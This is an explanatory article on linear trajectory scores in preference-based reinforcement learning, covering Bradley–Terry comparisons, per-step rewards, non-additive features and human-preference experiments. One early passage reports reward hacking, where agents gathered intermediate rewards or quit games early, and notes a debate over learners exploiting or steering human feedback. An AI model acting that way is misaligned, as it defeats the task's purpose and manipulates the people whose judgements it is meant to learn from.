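# Linear trajectory scores in preference learning

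## Learning from comparisons of trajectories

A linear trajectory score is a number that rates one complete run of a task. To compute it, one measures a few features of the run, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. Usually, a person repeatedly picks the better of two runs, and after enough comparisons a learning algorithm finds weights whose scores agree with those choices. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Roboticists have used it to teach driving styles and arm movements. Similar human comparisons also help train the language models behind chatbots, with a far larger model in place of the weighted sum.

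Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the learner takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The run ends after H steps, where H is the horizon. The full sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is a trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because outcomes can be random, one policy can produce many trajectories. In the textbook version, a designer also supplies a per-step reward r(s,a) for every state and action. The sum of these rewards over a trajectory is its return, and the learner searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

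All of this presupposes that somebody can write r down.

### Why ask for comparisons

Specifying a reward function by hand can be hard, even for a familiar task like driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. These items are easy to name, but a reward function must also specify exactly how much each one counts relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state these weights with confidence, even though they could both drive. They reported that engineers tend to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

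Wrong reward values can do damage because a learner optimises whatever reward it receives. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) point out in *Dueling RL* that small changes in the reward can produce very different behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward while missing the purpose of the task. Some agents gathered intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

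A person who cannot write the reward can still demonstrate the desired behaviour, rate behaviour with numbers, or compare two examples of it. Demonstrations work poorly when the machine is awkward to operate. With a robot arm, the demonstrator has to set many joints consistently at every moment, not only the position of the hand. According to the survey, people also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. For example, they drive differently from how they want to be driven. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) say in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people do not reliably rate a robot's actions with numbers.

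Comparing trajectories demands much less of people, who need not be able to perform the task or keep a numerical scale consistent from one question to the next. An introductory post by the Stanford AI Lab cites decades-old psychological research that found people answer such questions fairly reliably when they have few options to choose among. Comparisons do not remove every danger, though. Kaufmann and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether a learner might exploit errors in human judgement, or even steer people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

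Comparisons are easy for people to answer, but each answer reveals little. When a person chooses between a trajectory in which a car speeds up at an intersection and one in which a car slows down, the choice carries at most one bit of information, however long the trajectories are (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021, *APReL*). A model with millions of parameters therefore needs a great many such answers, or some other source of information. This is the main practical reason for describing a trajectory by a handful of features and learning one weight for each.

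### From features to probabilities

Write Φ(τ) for the trajectory features, a vector of d numbers that describes a whole trajectory, and w for the weights, an unknown vector of the same length. Each weight fixes how much its feature counts, and in which direction. The linear trajectory score is

w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + … + w_dΦ_d(τ).

This formula can be derived from a per-step reward. Let the step features φ(s,a) be d numbers that describe a single state and action, and let the reward be r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). The return is the sum of these rewards over the steps. Since w is the same at every step, the return equals w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = Σφ(s,a). Trajectory features are additive if they are sums of step features, and non-additive otherwise. Bıyık and colleagues give this derivation for their software library and note that, because people compare whole trajectories, a designer can also define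 Φ directly, for example by treating early and late steps differently.

A policy's score is the expected score of the trajectories it produces. This equals the dot product of w and the policy's mean features, which are the expected value of Φ(τ) over those trajectories. The score therefore depends on the policy only through its d mean features, whatever the size of the state space.

It remains to connect scores to answers. If people never wavered, τ₁ would win exactly when its score was higher, that is, when w·ΔΦ > 0, where ΔΦ = Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂) is the feature difference of the pair. People do waver, above all when two trajectories are about equally good. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

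P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = σ(w·Φ(τ₁) − w·Φ(τ₂)) = σ(w·ΔΦ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Chess ratings use the same curve to compare players instead of trajectories. There are reasons to doubt that human judgement follows this curve, but the question is an empirical one.

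In code, the model becomes yes-or-no classification. Imitation's software documentation, *Preference Comparisons*, describes the difference in returns as the logit, the number that σ converts into a probability. Training makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. With a linear score, the classifier's inputs are the feature differences, and the procedure is logistic regression.

### A robot with a tray

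For example, a robot might carry a tray across a room in four steps. Each step has two features: the metres of progress towards the far side, and whether a person is within one metre (1 for yes, 0 for no). Trajectory A goes straight across and passes close to somebody. Trajectory B takes a wider route and ends a metre short of the far side.

| Step | A: progress | A: person near | B: progress | B: person near |
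|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The trajectory features are the sums Φ(A) = (4, 2) and Φ(B) = (3, 0). Let the person's weights be w = (1, −1), so that one step close to somebody cancels one metre of progress. Then A scores 4 − 2 = 2 and B scores 3 − 0 = 3. B leads by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model a person with exactly these weights picks B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and A about one time in four.

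The learner is given Φ(A), Φ(B) and the person's choice, but not the weights. The feature difference is Φ(A) − Φ(B) = (1, 2), so A gains one more metre and spends two more steps near a person. With w = (1, −0.5), the two trajectories tie at 3. With a smaller penalty, w = (1, −0.25), A scores 3.5 to B's 3 and is chosen with probability 0.62. A choice of B is therefore evidence that a step near a person outweighs half a metre of progress. The evidence is weak because people often err when they are unsure, and it doesn't show how much larger the penalty is. A pair with a different ratio of extra metres to extra steps near a person would test a different trade-off.

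The linear score also applies to mean features. A policy that follows A half the time and B the other half has mean features (3.5, 1) and an expected score of 2.5, midway between the scores of A and B.

Published experiments use features about as simple as these. *CRED* (2026), a study of tabletop robots, describes a trajectory by four numbers: its length, and how many of its waypoints (the recorded positions along the path) lie over fruit, over accessories and over electronics. The weights that define the correct behaviour in its simulations are −1.0 for length, −0.1 for fruit, −0.1 for accessories and −2.0 for electronics. A waypoint over electronics therefore lowers the score twenty times as much as a waypoint over fruit.

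*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses an example even closer to the tray, a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. The four relevant features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. Four other objects on the table, including an apple, are irrelevant to the task, and the learner has to find that out. The features are summed along the trajectory, and the basic model of the answers is Bradley–Terry. Roboticists still use the weighted sum more than twenty years after Abbeel and Ng.

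### Early statements of the idea

Abbeel and Ng's learner used demonstrations from an expert instead of comparisons. They assumed that the expert was trying to maximise a reward w·φ(s) with known features and unknown weights. They defined a policy's feature expectations as its mean features, with later steps discounted. If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two expected returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without learning the expert's weights.

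The saving is large. In one test, Abbeel and Ng described a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. They also proved a bound on the number of demonstrations sufficient for a given accuracy. The bound grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features and does not include the number of states. Learning from comparisons loses part of this advantage, because the learner has no expert feature expectations to imitate and must learn something about the weights themselves.

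Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when Akrour's and Cheng's groups introduced it independently. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied a linear score to whole trajectories of a robot arm at a grocery checkout, where a knife should stay away from people and a heavy item should not pass over a fragile one. The robot proposes the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights. The user either accepts it or supplies a somewhat better one, by clicking on an alternative or by pushing the arm into a new position. Each correction amounts to a comparison in which the user prefers the improved trajectory to the proposed one.

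The learning rule adds the feature difference to the weights. In the tray example, the weights start at w = (1, 0), which ignores people. The robot proposes A, which scores 4 against 3 for B, and the user corrects it to B. The update adds Φ(B) − Φ(A) = (−1, −2), so the new weights are (0, −2). B now scores 0 and A scores −4. But the update has also reduced the weight on progress to zero, only because B covers less ground, and later corrections have to restore it. Jain and colleagues showed that, over many rounds, the average loss per round nonetheless shrinks at the same rate as if the user had supplied the best trajectory every time. Their result does not require the Bradley–Terry model, only that a correction gains, on average, some fixed fraction of the possible improvement, up to an allowance for error.

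Their features included more than sums over steps. Many were maxima and minima, such as the highest and lowest position of the wrist in each third of the movement. Others measured how much the object oscillated, which can be missed when each position is judged separately, since a mug that bobs up and down may be in an acceptable position at every moment.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had people choose between two trajectories of a simulated car, using a program that picked informative pairs. In their follow-up a year later, Bıyık and Sadigh wrote the model in the form that has since become common, with a score linear in trajectory features, a feature difference for each question, and a logistic curve for the noise in the answers. Also in 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* replaced the environment's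 reward signal with a human overseer's comparisons of short trajectory segments. Its stated aim was to produce behaviour that the overseer prefers while asking as few questions as possible.

Pacchiano and colleagues formalized reinforcement learning with a linear trajectory score. In each round, the learner runs two policies, obtains one trajectory from each, and receives one bit indicating which trajectory won. The map Φ is known but w is not, and the comparison outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner's regret is the total score lost over all rounds by not using the best policy from the start. They gave algorithms with proven upper bounds on this regret. They also dropped earlier theory's assumption that features are additive, so the best policy may have to depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, not just the current state.

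When the features are additive, a trajectory score is a return, and standard reinforcement learning applies. But if the features include maxima, minima or oscillations, the score may not correspond to any reward for single steps.

A person's comparisons constrain only the relative ordering of trajectory clips and do not single out one per-step reward, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Similarly, in the tray example, a single choice of B fits a wide range of weights.

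Bıyık and colleagues call linearity a common assumption that keeps their calculations tractable. That is a reason of convenience, not evidence about people, whose preferences may not be linear. Somebody might forgive one step near a bystander but strongly object to a second. No weight on the number of close steps can express that, because each close step changes the weighted sum by the same amount.

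## When a trajectory score amounts to a per-step reward

People compare whole trajectories, but a robot chooses its actions one at a time. When the features are additive, the weights learned from those comparisons also give a reward for each step, w·φ(s,a), without anyone having to judge individual steps, because these rewards add up to the trajectory score, w·Φ(τ). With w = (1, −1), the four steps of trajectory A in the tray example have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and those of B have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The totals are the trajectory scores, 2 and 3. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this conversion in its method, EARS, which learns weights from comparisons of summed features and then applies them to every transition.

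Once each step has a reward, ordinary planning works. Let V_h(s) be the highest expected score that the robot can still collect from state s at step h. As *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) recounts, Richard Bellman noticed that expected sums of rewards obey a recursion. For the best policy it reads

V_h(s) = max over a of [ w·φ(s,a) + expected value of V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and V is zero after the last step. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards, filling in one number per state and step. A task with 64 states and 50 steps needs 3,200 numbers, although the number of possible trajectories is astronomical. The best action depends on the current state and on how many steps remain, but not on how the robot got there.

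Additive features can describe any per-step reward if there are enough of them. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, with a separate feature for every combination of step number, state and action. Each feature equals 1 if the trajectory contains its combination and 0 otherwise, so the feature's weight is the reward for that combination. No choice of additive features can capture an effect that depends on how several steps combine.

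### Why the function of the sums has to be affine

The preference of somebody who forgives one close step but not a second is of this kind. A designer might try to accommodate it by keeping the summed features and replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function f, such as a neural network. The score is then f(Φ(τ)). For ordinary planning to apply, there must be a step term g(s,a) with

f(Σφ(s,a)) = Σg(s,a) for every trajectory.

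This requirement is very restrictive. Assume that f is continuous, that the step features range over a convex set containing the zero vector, and that any sequence of them can occur. Then g depends only on the step features, because replacing a step with another that has the same features leaves the left side unchanged.

Now take a trajectory with step features x at one step, y at another and zero at the remaining H − 2. The requirement gives

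f(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) + (H − 2)g(0).

Setting y to zero gives f(x) = g(x) + (H − 1)g(0), and setting both to zero gives f(0) = H·g(0). Combining the three equations,

f(x + y) − f(0) = [f(x) − f(0)] + [f(y) − f(0)].

The function g(x) = f(x) − f(0) therefore satisfies g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only continuous solutions are linear, so f(x) = c·x + b for some vector c and constant b. Since b is the same for all trajectories, it cancels in every comparison, and f is equivalent to a linear trajectory score with weights c.

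If a person's penalty is 1 for one close step and 4 for two, the reward for a close step would have to depend on whether there had been one before. The derivation requires that step features can occur in any sequence. If the room's layout lets a robot pass close to somebody at most once, the extra penalty never applies, and a per-step reward reproduces the person's preferences exactly.

A neural network that scores a trajectory from its summed features can rank trajectories without giving a reward for any single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used one of their baselines only for ranking. A network that takes in the features of one step at a time avoids this problem, because the trajectory's score is then defined as the sum of the network's outputs over its steps.

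The function σ is increasing, so σ(w·Φ(τ)) puts trajectories in the same order as w·Φ(τ). If every action has a certain outcome, the same trajectory maximises both. Under uncertainty, however, the policy with the highest expected σ(w·Φ(τ)) may not have the highest expected w·Φ(τ). *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (2020) makes a similar observation about rewards that are multiplied instead of added. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the two optimisation problems are equivalent only when the transitions involve no uncertainty.

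Chatterji and colleagues study a learner that maximises the expected value of σ(w·Φ(τ)), which in their setting is the probability that a person calls the run a success. They stress that the best policy may depend on the history even when the features are additive. For example, a robot at its last step might choose between leaving its score unchanged and taking a gamble that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. If its score so far is −3, the gamble raises the expected value of σ from 0.05 to 0.25. If its score so far is +3, the gamble lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75. The best action therefore differs between the two cases even though the state is the same. A learner that maximises the expected score would be indifferent between the two actions in both cases. Under further assumptions about the features, they show that approximate dynamic programming can still find a nearly optimal policy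 in polynomial time.

### Minima, thresholds and visits to two rooms

Some features are not sums. The tray robot's distance to the nearest person, in metres at each of four steps, might be as follows.

| Distances | Sum | Minimum | Steps closer than one metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |

If distance is the only step feature, the top two trajectories get the same score whatever the weight, although most people would object to the one in which the robot comes within half a metre. The minimum distance distinguishes them, but so does an additive feature that equals 1 at each step where the robot is closer than one metre. A preference that seems to concern the whole trajectory may therefore require only a better step feature.

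The count of close steps is still not the minimum, as the last row shows, and no other step feature can add up to the minimum either. Suppose a trajectory has two steps, each with a distance of 0.5 or 3.5. For an additive feature, the values for (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5) must have the same total as the values for (0.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 0.5), because both totals contain the same step terms. But the minima add up to 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 for the first pair and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the second.

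A bonus for visiting both of two rooms fails more badly, because no step reward can reproduce even the order of the trajectories. Suppose a robot has time for two trips from a hall, each to the kitchen or the bedroom, and the person prefers any run that covers both rooms to any run that repeats one. A step reward that agreed with this would give the two mixed runs a higher combined total than the two repeated runs. But each pair of runs contains one first trip and one second trip to each room, so the combined totals must be equal.

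The same bonus makes the best action depend on history. Suppose only one room, chosen with equal chances, is unlocked for the first trip, and both are open afterwards. When the robot returns to the hall, its state is the same whichever room it visited. Any policy that depends only on the state, even a randomised one, therefore earns the bonus half the time, while a policy that also uses the record of the first trip can earn it every time. Minimum distance has a similar effect. A robot that has already passed somebody at half a metre does not lower its score by doing so again, so it may as well take a shortcut that a robot that has kept farther away should avoid.

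Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the limits of step rewards in general and proved that some trajectory orderings, some policy orderings and some sets of acceptable policies match no reward defined on states and actions. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. This is feasible for trajectories because, once the ordering is listed, each requirement that τ₁ rank above τ₂ is a linear inequality in the unknown step rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for narrower classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones, in which the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average.

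Not all of these negative results carry over to trajectory scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. They produce the same trajectories, so a trajectory score could not distinguish them either.

Published experiments use non-additive features. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, tested a learner on an 8-by-8 grid where it should collect three coins and then reach a goal within 50 steps. One feature per coin records whether the learner picked it up. If the state is only the learner's position, this feature is not a sum over steps, because a second visit to the coin's cell must add nothing.

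Pacchiano and colleagues say the number of history-dependent policies grows faster than exponentially. They also proved that the policies that could be optimal for some choice of weights form a much smaller family, and that the logarithm of its size is polynomial. This keeps their regret bounds manageable but does not give a fast way to find the best policy.

### Adding memory to the state

In all these examples, history matters only because the state leaves out information that a designer can add. For the two rooms, the state needs one flag for each room, which switches on at the first visit and stays on. The bonus then becomes a reward for the step that switches on the second flag.

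For the minimum distance, the state stores the smallest distance so far, and the reward at each step is the change in that number. If the distances along a trajectory are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the robot receives 3.5 at the first step and then 0, −3 and 0, which add up to the minimum of 0.5. Each reward is multiplied by the feature's weight. The robot uses the added memory only when it plans, and the weights are learned as before because Φ(τ) and the comparisons don't change.

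*Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, a 2026 paper on planning measurements, suggests as a rule of thumb that the designer list every quantity the reward refers to and check whether the state already determines it. If not, the designer adds an accumulator to the state, such as a running total for a budget or a flag that switches on when the trajectory first leaves a safe region.

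The accumulators are often small. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists many summaries that a program can update one reward at a time. A minimum or maximum requires storing one number, and a range requires two, the largest and smallest rewards so far.

Adding memory to the state also allows a score computed by a neural network from summed features to be written as a per-step reward. The state carries the running sums, and the reward at each step is the change in the network's output. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same method for non-linear functions of several rewards, which otherwise do not fit Bellman's recursion. With d features, however, the state grows by d numbers, which may be continuous.

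Exact dynamic programming needs a table entry for every combination of state and memory, so a flag doubles the table, and a running minimum rounded to 20 levels makes it 20 times as large. In the coin task, three flags turn 64 cells into at most 512 states, which is manageable. Ten coins would give about 65,000. Storing the complete history requires far more. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the complexity as on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. For 64 cells, four moves and 50 steps, that is more than 10⁹¹. In that paper's own problem, which combines objectives with different discount rates, one additional number per objective is enough. The table size therefore depends mainly on whether the features have a compact running summary.

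Tang and colleagues change the recursion instead of the state. To maximise a minimum, for instance, they set each state's value to the smaller of the current reward and the next state's value. This works when outcomes are certain, because raising the future minimum never lowers the overall minimum. When outcomes are random, averaging before taking the minimum can overstate the result. If the current reward is 3 and the future minimum is 1 or 5 with equal chances, the overall minimum averages 2, but averaging the future first gives 3. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for maxima swapped the two operations in this way, and later work corrected it by adding variables to the state. A linear score often combines a minimum with sums such as progress. The planner then generally has to track the minimum so far anyway, because it determines how much another close pass would lower the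 score.

### Linearity depends on the features

Any score is linear in some set of features. For example, each trajectory can have its own feature, equal to 1 for that trajectory and 0 for all others, with the trajectory's score as the weight. The weighted sum then reproduces the two-room bonus, the minimum distance or an arbitrary ranking. A single feature is enough if it equals the person's score.

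The claim that someone's preferences are linear therefore has no content until the features are fixed. With one feature per trajectory, the claim rules nothing out, and a comparison of two trajectories teaches the learner nothing about a third. A task with two states, two actions and ten steps has up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, such features. The step-by-step features of Chatterji and colleagues number only 40 for the same task. They cannot represent the two-room bonus, but this restriction makes the linearity assumption useful, because each comparison now carries information about every other trajectory that shares some of the steps.

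### Mean score and win rate

The usual way to rank policies is by the mean score of each policy's trajectories. This mean depends only on w and the policy's mean features, even when the features are non-additive, as long as each trajectory's features are computed before averaging. For example, if the minimum distance is 0.5 metres in half of the runs and 3.5 metres in the other half, the mean feature is 2 metres, though no run has a minimum of 2 metres.

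One could instead compare two policies by how often a person would prefer a run of one to a run of the other. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines this win rate as the average, over pairs of outputs, of the probability that the first is preferred to the second. The definition does not require the Bradley–Terry model. With that model and a linear score, the win rate is the expected value of σ(w·ΔΦ).

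The two criteria can disagree. Suppose that the score of policy 1 minus the score of policy 2 is +4 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8. The mean difference is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so the policies tie on mean score. The win rate of policy 1 is

0.2 × σ(4) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.269 ≈ 0.41.

Raising the +4 to +4.5 puts policy 1 ahead by 0.1 on mean score, but it still wins only 41 per cent of comparisons because σ flattens out. A lead of 4 does not make a win four times as likely as a lead of 1 does.

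Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another as σ of the difference in their mean scores, which is exactly one half in this example. This definition is convenient, and under it the policy with the highest mean score is also the most likely to win, but it does not measure how often people would pick one policy's runs over the other's.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper on training from pairwise preferences, gives an example with three options that score 0, log 9 and log 2. If a policy can choose freely, always picking the second option gives both the highest mean score and the highest win rate. The two criteria disagree if a policy must choose the first option twice as often as the second. Mean score then favours picking the first option two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, with a mean of 0.73 against 0.69 for always picking the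 third. Win rate favours always picking the third, which beats the mixture about 50.5 per cent of the time. Random transitions restrict a robot in a similar way, because it cannot pick its trajectory freely. Where outcomes are certain and the robot can follow any trajectory, the criteria agree, since the highest-scoring trajectory is also the most likely to win against any opponent.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a form of win rate is the only evaluation based on preference data alone. Using the mean score also requires assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two trajectories' scores is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. Averaging scores therefore means averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. This helps when a few runs are disastrous, because one disaster in a hundred runs changes the win rate by at most 0.01, however bad it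 is, while the mean score falls in proportion to its severity. But it is hard to estimate severity from comparisons, because a person picks the other trajectory almost every time whether the score gap is 10 or 100.

Planning is easier when the objective is the mean score than when it is the win rate against a fixed opponent. The win rate is the mean of a non-linear function of w·Φ(τ), so by the argument above it does not reduce to a per-step reward, even when the features are additive. To maximize it, the planner would have to include the running score in the state.

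### Finding a policy

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest mean score if the transitions are known, the table is small enough, and either the features are additive or the designer has added the necessary memory.

In many robotics problems, the next state of an arm or a simulated car follows with certainty from its current state and action. A program can then search directly over whole sequences of actions for the highest w·Φ(τ). This trajectory optimisation needs neither a per-step reward nor added memory, because the plan fixes the entire run in advance. The checkout robot of Jain and colleagues could therefore use minima and maxima as features and still propose trajectories by their total score. If a disturbance forces the robot to replan partway through, the program must account for what has already happened, such as the smallest distance so far.

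When outcomes are random and memory is too expensive, the learner can receive a reward of zero at every step but the last, and the full trajectory score there. This does not make the last reward a function of the current state, so Bellman's recursion still fails. Some learning methods do without it. Elahi and colleagues, whose learner receives graded scores of whole runs instead of comparisons, use REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy's parameters θ in the direction

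expected value of R(τ) × Σ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t),

where R(τ) is the estimated score of the run and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Actions from high-scoring runs become more likely. The formula uses only the total, so it does not matter whether the features are additive.

In the coin task, they estimated this expectation from 50 sampled trajectories at a time and report that the learner found an optimal policy. But they searched only policies that depend on the current cell alone, because policies with memory often become intractable over long horizons. Each move in their grid goes astray with probability 0.09, so the learner can miss a coin. It then acts in each later cell as it would have if it had collected the coin, even where turning back would earn a higher score.

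## Whether people judge a trajectory by a weighted sum

The Bradley–Terry model with a linear trajectory score assumes that the person answering has a single score for each trajectory, that this score is a weighted sum of features, that every step counts equally when the features are additive, and that the person's errors depend only on the gap between the two scores. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and each rules out something an experimenter could observe.

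| Assumption | An observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| A single score exists | The person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| It is a weighted sum | The choice changes when both trajectories gain the same features |
| Every step counts equally | The choice changes when the same events happen in a different order |
| Errors depend only on the score gap | Two pairs with equal gaps have different error rates |

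The tray robot gives a simple test of the weighted sum. A person chooses between runs with summed features (4, 1) and (3, 0), and then between runs with (4, 2) and (3, 1). In both pairs, the first run has one more metre and one more step near somebody, so a linear score predicts the same choice both times. Somebody who tolerates one close step but not two would choose (4, 1) in the first pair and (3, 1) in the second.

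### Summed reward and regret

Researchers often show people short trajectory segments rather than whole runs. The linear score of a segment is the sum of its step rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people judge a segment by how far its behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than by this sum. They call this shortfall the segment's regret, which describes a single piece of behaviour, unlike the regret of a learner.

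Let V(s) again be the best expected score still available from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected score if the robot takes action a there and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

Σ[V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t)].

Each term in a segment's regret is zero if the action was optimal and positive otherwise. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1), so the model keeps the Bradley–Terry curve and changes only its input.

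When every action has a certain outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel. With a linear reward, the regret is

V(s_start) − w·Φ − V(s_end), where V(s) = max over policies π of w·ψ^π(s).

Φ is the sum of step features over the segment, and ψ^π(s) is policy π's mean features from s onwards, also called its successor features. The weights also appear inside two maxima. Since the best policy can change with the weights, regret is not linear in w, so fitting it is no longer ordinary logistic regression. Knox and colleagues compute ψ in advance for a fixed set of policies and use a smoothed maximum over that set.

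The two models disagree on the following pair of segments. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is five moves away at the start. In one segment the vehicle makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away from it and picks up a coin on the second.

| | Towards the goal | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
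| Summed reward | −2 | −1 |
| V at the start | 45 | 45 |
| V at the end | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

A person picks the coin segment with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 if they judge by summed reward, but picks the segment towards the goal with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95 if they judge by regret. Because the two segments have the same number of moves and differ only in the coin, a learner that assumes summed reward will lower its weight on coins if the person picks the segment towards the goal, even though the person likes coins.

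The disagreement disappears for whole runs that start in the same state, if outcomes are certain. No reward remains at the end of either run and the starting values cancel, so the run with the higher score has the lower regret. Showing people complete trajectories therefore avoids much of the problem.

Regret and summed reward can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so regret counts against the purchase, while summed reward counts the winnings in its favor. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

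### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

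They measured each model's average loss on held-out data, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. Guessing at even odds gives a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Regret is clearly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 0.57, and the summed-reward model about 0.54. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can get below 0.69 on those answers.

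When a separate analysis held the difference in summed reward fixed, people's choices still correlated with how much each segment had improved the vehicle's position (rank correlation of at least 0.3). So where a segment starts and ends affects people's choices in a way that its summed reward doesn't capture.

The regret model's better description of people's answers also helped learning. When trained on roughly 18 to 90 answers, it produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both models always produced one. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which had learned policies worse than random behaviour without that batch.

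The researchers taught participants a reward that was itself a weighted sum and studied only how they turned it into choices, so the experiment does not test whether people's own preferences are linear. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in a task they do not know well.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

One response is to keep the convenient model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of delivery task. In one experiment, they showed people each segment's summed reward or its regret. In another, they taught people to calculate one or the other, and in a variant the participants then judged segments from an unfamiliar task. The mildest intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which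 path do you prefer?", while the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Target model | Participants (intervention, control) | Answers closer to target | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
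| Training, same task | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new task | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The display had a clear effect, but using it requires already knowing the reward that the comparisons are meant to help learn. Training and rewording are practical alternatives, but they were tested on nine or ten people per group, and the researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a significance test.

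Regret training may have failed in the new task because of fatigue, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained on summed reward fitted summed reward.

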